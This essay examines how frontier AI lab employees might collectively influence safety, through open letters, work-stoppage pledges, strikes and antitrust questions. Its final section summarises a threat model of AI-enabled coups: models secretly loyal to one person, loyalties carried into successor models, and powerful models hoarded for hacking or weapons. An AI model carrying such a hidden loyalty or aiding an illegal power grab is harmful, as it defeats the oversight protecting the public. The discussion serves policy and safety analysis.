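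The labs may not always depend on a small number of researchers. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely expects those researchers to keep their leverage only until AI can do their work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This shows that the labs are becoming less dependent on staff, but writing code is only part of research, so it doesn't show that they can already do without them.

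Many staff worry about AI, but that doesn't always make them willing to stop building it. Anthropic has long attracted people who fear AI and think a careful company should build it first. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, two current colleagues backed some of his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, evidently shared some of Coxon's fears but decided to stay.

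Departures like Coxon's can leave behind staff who are less inclined to act, in line with Hirschman's warning about exit. At least four people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day had left their employers by late October: Coxon, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned, and OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang. Four out of more than a thousand is too few to weaken the group much, but these four were unusually willing to take risks.

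### The letter for California's SB 1047

In September 2024, staff tried to influence California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm.

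More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's SB 1047 after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said, after lawmakers amended it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Writing in a personal capacity, the employees warned that powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Their most useful contribution was to say that companies could feasibly test for such dangers, because some of them knew at first hand what the testing involved.

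Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Staff had testified that testing was feasible, but this did not address either objection. The signers also had no leverage over Newsom, since they had not threatened to do anything if he vetoed the bill. Investors and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had lobbied him against it.

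A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. The law drew on the recommendations of an expert panel Newsom had set up, and those recommendations explain its content better than the staff letter does.

The campaign for SB 53 led to unusual public criticism from inside OpenAI. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported the law, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not look good, and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He kept his job. Less than a year later Encode helped organise *Pacing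 the Frontier*, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and OpenAI endorsed it.

Staff have also donated to political candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, while Anthropic has funded a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. Pho and Waldron (2026) showed in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's workers sided with Anthropic in their political giving. Because a donation costs money, it is better evidence of what people believe than a signature. But individual donations are not collective action, and they are limited in size. Federal law caps a person's gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars per election, while groups like Leading the Future can accept unlimited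 sums.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest safety statement by lab staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

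The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Drake Thomas, a signer at Anthropic, was much more alarmed and put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Other signers had doubts about the request, The Decoder reported. Achiam did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. The organisers won wide support partly by leaving open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

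A copy of the first day's list shows 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, gives a total of 1,224 for the next day. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 at the start of August. At OpenAI, 394 employees had signed by October.

Signers had to prove where they worked, for example with a company email address, but could withhold their names from the public, as 267 of the first 1,134 did. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) estimated that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed. At Google the share was about one in a thousand, though most of its staff do not develop AI models.

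Lab leaders also signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Stan reported that both companies officially endorsed the statement on the first day.

Meta did not support the statement. On the day it came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a newspaper article arguing that it was dangerous to believe AI could be safe only if power over it was extremely concentrated. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement anyway. Zuckerberg's objection is serious, because a body that could slow every lab would have great power over the technology. The signers did not explain how they would limit that power.

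Other critics accused the labs of self-interest. Huxiu relays a question from an online forum about whether the leading American companies were trying to change the rules because a Chinese open model, Kimi K3, had just caught up with them. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who had signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he knew some of the other signers and believed they were sincere. He suspected that critics looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

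He is probably right that his colleagues are sincere, since many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But their companies could still endorse the same statement for commercial reasons. Whether pacing would protect the leading labs from competition depends on the rules. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict the leaders, while an expensive licensing system could keep smaller companies out.

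By early December 2026 the US government had not announced an international effort of the kind the signers requested. Before the statement appeared, the Trump administration had shown that it could delay AI when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks. But that restricted the use of finished models rather than the pace of developing new ones. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited the labs' top scientists when he asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause development, and he threatened Senate action if they refused. The Speaker of the House rejected a moratorium in September.

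### Is it dissent if management agrees?

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was dissent for Meta employees, who contradicted their chief executive, but hardly so for employees of Anthropic or OpenAI. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI employees took little risk by signing, so the 394 signatures do not show how many of the company's staff would oppose management over safety.

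No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute counted only 15 signatures from the three companies' current staff: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Nine months later, more than a thousand staff signed a milder demand that management supported. Management's approval cannot explain the whole difference, because a ban is a much stronger demand and the Hugging Face breach happened between the two calls. Still, the increase suggests that staff sign far more readily when the demand is mild and their bosses agree with it.

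An endorsed statement can be useful to dissenters later. Altman and Amodei will find it harder to dismiss an employee who says that development is moving too fast, because they supported a statement to that effect. Staff elsewhere can also see how many of their counterparts share their concern. But the endorsements required very little of the companies, since the signers asked them for nothing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at the frontier labs, but that word fits the staff who publicly backed Coxon's warnings about their own employer much better than it fits the signers of a statement that their employer had endorsed.

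### Pledges to stop work

A coordinated pause in work on AI capabilities would require a greater sacrifice from staff, who have not yet tried one on a large scale. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research.

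Under the proposal, organisers would first survey staff to find out which terms they would accept. They would then collect pledges on a secure website, check where each person worked, and keep the names secret unless enough people signed. Meanwhile, the site would publish the number of pledges at each lab without identifying the lab. This addresses the problem of people waiting for their colleagues, since nobody would have to stop work alone. The model was biologists' voluntary halt to research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. But those biologists gave up a distant possibility, whereas AI researchers would be stopping the main work of companies that pay them extremely well.

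Requiring every lab to take part protects signers from helping a competitor, but it also makes the pledge unlikely to take effect. The proposal tentatively lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 60% chance of reaching the minimum, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 3%. With only the first four labs, it would be about 13%.

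Even these figures are probably too optimistic. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had at most 18 signatures from xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek combined, and it did not ask anyone to stop work. Researchers in China and those on work visas in the United States would risk more than their colleagues. It is also difficult to verify someone's employment at a lab without alerting the lab.

Organisers could use a "dominant assurance contract", designed by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, which pays people who sign if too few others do. This makes signing worthwhile even for someone who expects the effort to fail. But $500 would mean little to a researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares, and promising hundreds of people a payment large enough to matter would be very expensive.

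Staff at an AI company could promise to resign together if it crossed agreed red lines on safety. A third party could hold the names, tell management how many people had signed, and judge whether the company had crossed a line. This would make the threat more credible than a vague statement of concern. The lines would be hard to choose, because nobody will believe that staff would give up their shares over a minor breach, but if the lines are too loose, the resignations may come too late. Managers could also keep within the wording while defeating its purpose.

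### Staff bodies, strikes and antitrust law

A permanent body for staff from several labs could agree on warning signs in advance and let people compare what they see. Staff already cooperate informally. Mikita Balesni was doing so on monitorability when OpenAI fired him. Whatever the facts of his dismissal, it shows why a staff body would need clear rules on confidential information.

Agreements between companies also raise antitrust problems. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slowing AI, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. By then, OpenAI,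 Anthropic and Google were working on a joint standards body, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The lawsuit is against companies, and staff are in a somewhat different legal position. Competitors may jointly ask the government for new rules, as the Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case in 1961, so a petition like *Pacing the Frontier* carries little antitrust risk. American law also generally lets employees jointly refuse to work in a labour dispute. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) the Court decided that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it joins employers in restricting competition. A pledge to stop work could therefore be legally weaker if managers helped with it. Even a stoppage that staff organised alone might lack clear legal protection if it aimed to limit the whole industry's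 output and had nothing to do with their own jobs.

thezvi quotes a suggestion by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that AI companies use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the government can approve voluntary industry agreements and protect the participants from antitrust claims. Such an agreement could cover safety practices, outside testing and coordinated delays. Staff could campaign for one without stopping work, but the government would have to be willing to approve it.

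A strike at one lab would avoid most antitrust problems, but the strikers could lose their jobs. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), American employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands. A strike purely to protect the public might not be legally protected in the United States or Britain.

According to Lovely, participants in the DeepMind organisers' "research strikes" would avoid detection by continuing with minor updates. This is closer to a deliberate slowdown than to an ordinary strike. It might delay a model, but it would give managers no reason to negotiate if they didn't notice it.

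A safety strike would also have to be selective, because the lab would become more dangerous if only the people who test and monitor models walked out. The researchers who improve capabilities would have to stop work, and they may be the least willing to do so. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that they might undermine a pause by breaking it or by joining a competitor and speeding up its work. It recommends that labs plan ahead by giving these employees early warning, other projects or even several years of paid leave.

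### Does it help if only one lab stops?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that competitive pressure keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. This is often called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. According to thezvi, he argues that the danger is now great enough to justify a lab stopping alone, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the others to stop.

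An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Two labs each count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, getting ahead of the other as a gain of 5, and falling behind as a loss of 5. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. The table gives one lab's expected score.

| | The other lab races | The other lab stops |
|---|---|---|
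| This lab races | −20 | −7 |
| This lab stops | −17 | −2 |

Stopping gives the better score in both columns, so Irving would be right. If the chances of catastrophe were a tenth as large, the scores when the other lab raced would be −2 for racing and −6.2 for stopping. When the other lab stopped, they would be 3.8 for racing and −0.2 for stopping. The labs would then face a true prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by racing whatever the other did, even though both would prefer both stopping (−0.2 each) to both racing (−2 each).

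The example also assumes that one lab's withdrawal makes the world safer. If the remaining lab were so careless that the chance of catastrophe stayed at 20%, the lab that stopped alone would score −25, which is worse than racing. Whether a strike improves safety likewise depends on which lab's staff walk out. A strike at the most careful lab could do harm, while one at the most reckless lab would be more useful but is less likely, because fewer worried people work there.

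thezvi did not yet agree with Irving in August, but was much less confident than two weeks earlier. The case for stopping alone becomes stronger as incidents get worse. For staff at a typical lab it is still weaker than the case for a joint slowdown, because a single lab's stoppage does nothing to restrain the others unless they choose to follow.

### Automation and the power to refuse

Staff can also protect the public by refusing to help their leaders do something illegal. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and those people can refuse, leak the plan or stop work. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar,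 argues that AI could remove this protection, because a leader would not need the consent of people whose jobs AI systems could do.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and follow that person's orders even when they are illegal.
- Insiders at a lab could give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive in later models if AI systems help to train their successors.
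- A few people could keep the most powerful models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons.

Today, a chief executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into an AI model would probably need help from several skilled people, and others might notice it during testing. Once AI does most of the research, a handful of people might be able to do it without anyone else knowing, because automation would have replaced the staff who could refuse to help and many of those who might notice.

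Human staff are not a very reliable check on a lab's leaders. Most scientists on the Manhattan Project stayed at work despite any doubts, and soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders. An AI system trained to follow the law might refuse more consistently. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups. But a model's refusal protects the public only if nobody can secretly retrain the model to comply, so someone independent of the lab's leaders has to be able to inspect the training.

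Customers may resist such safeguards. The Pentagon, for example, has asked for models that rarely refuse. A rule against following illegal orders is compatible with an "any lawful use" contract, but the model would sometimes have to judge whether an order was legal, and commanders may not trust its judgment.

The greatest weakness in the safety argument for collective action is that staff can demand these safeguards only while the labs still need their staff. Lovely thinks employees can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to dissuade the labs from automating AI research, the labs' main goal. If he is right, staff would do better to use their remaining leverage to win protections that would outlast it, such as permanent access for outside auditors and public rules on which orders a model must refuse.
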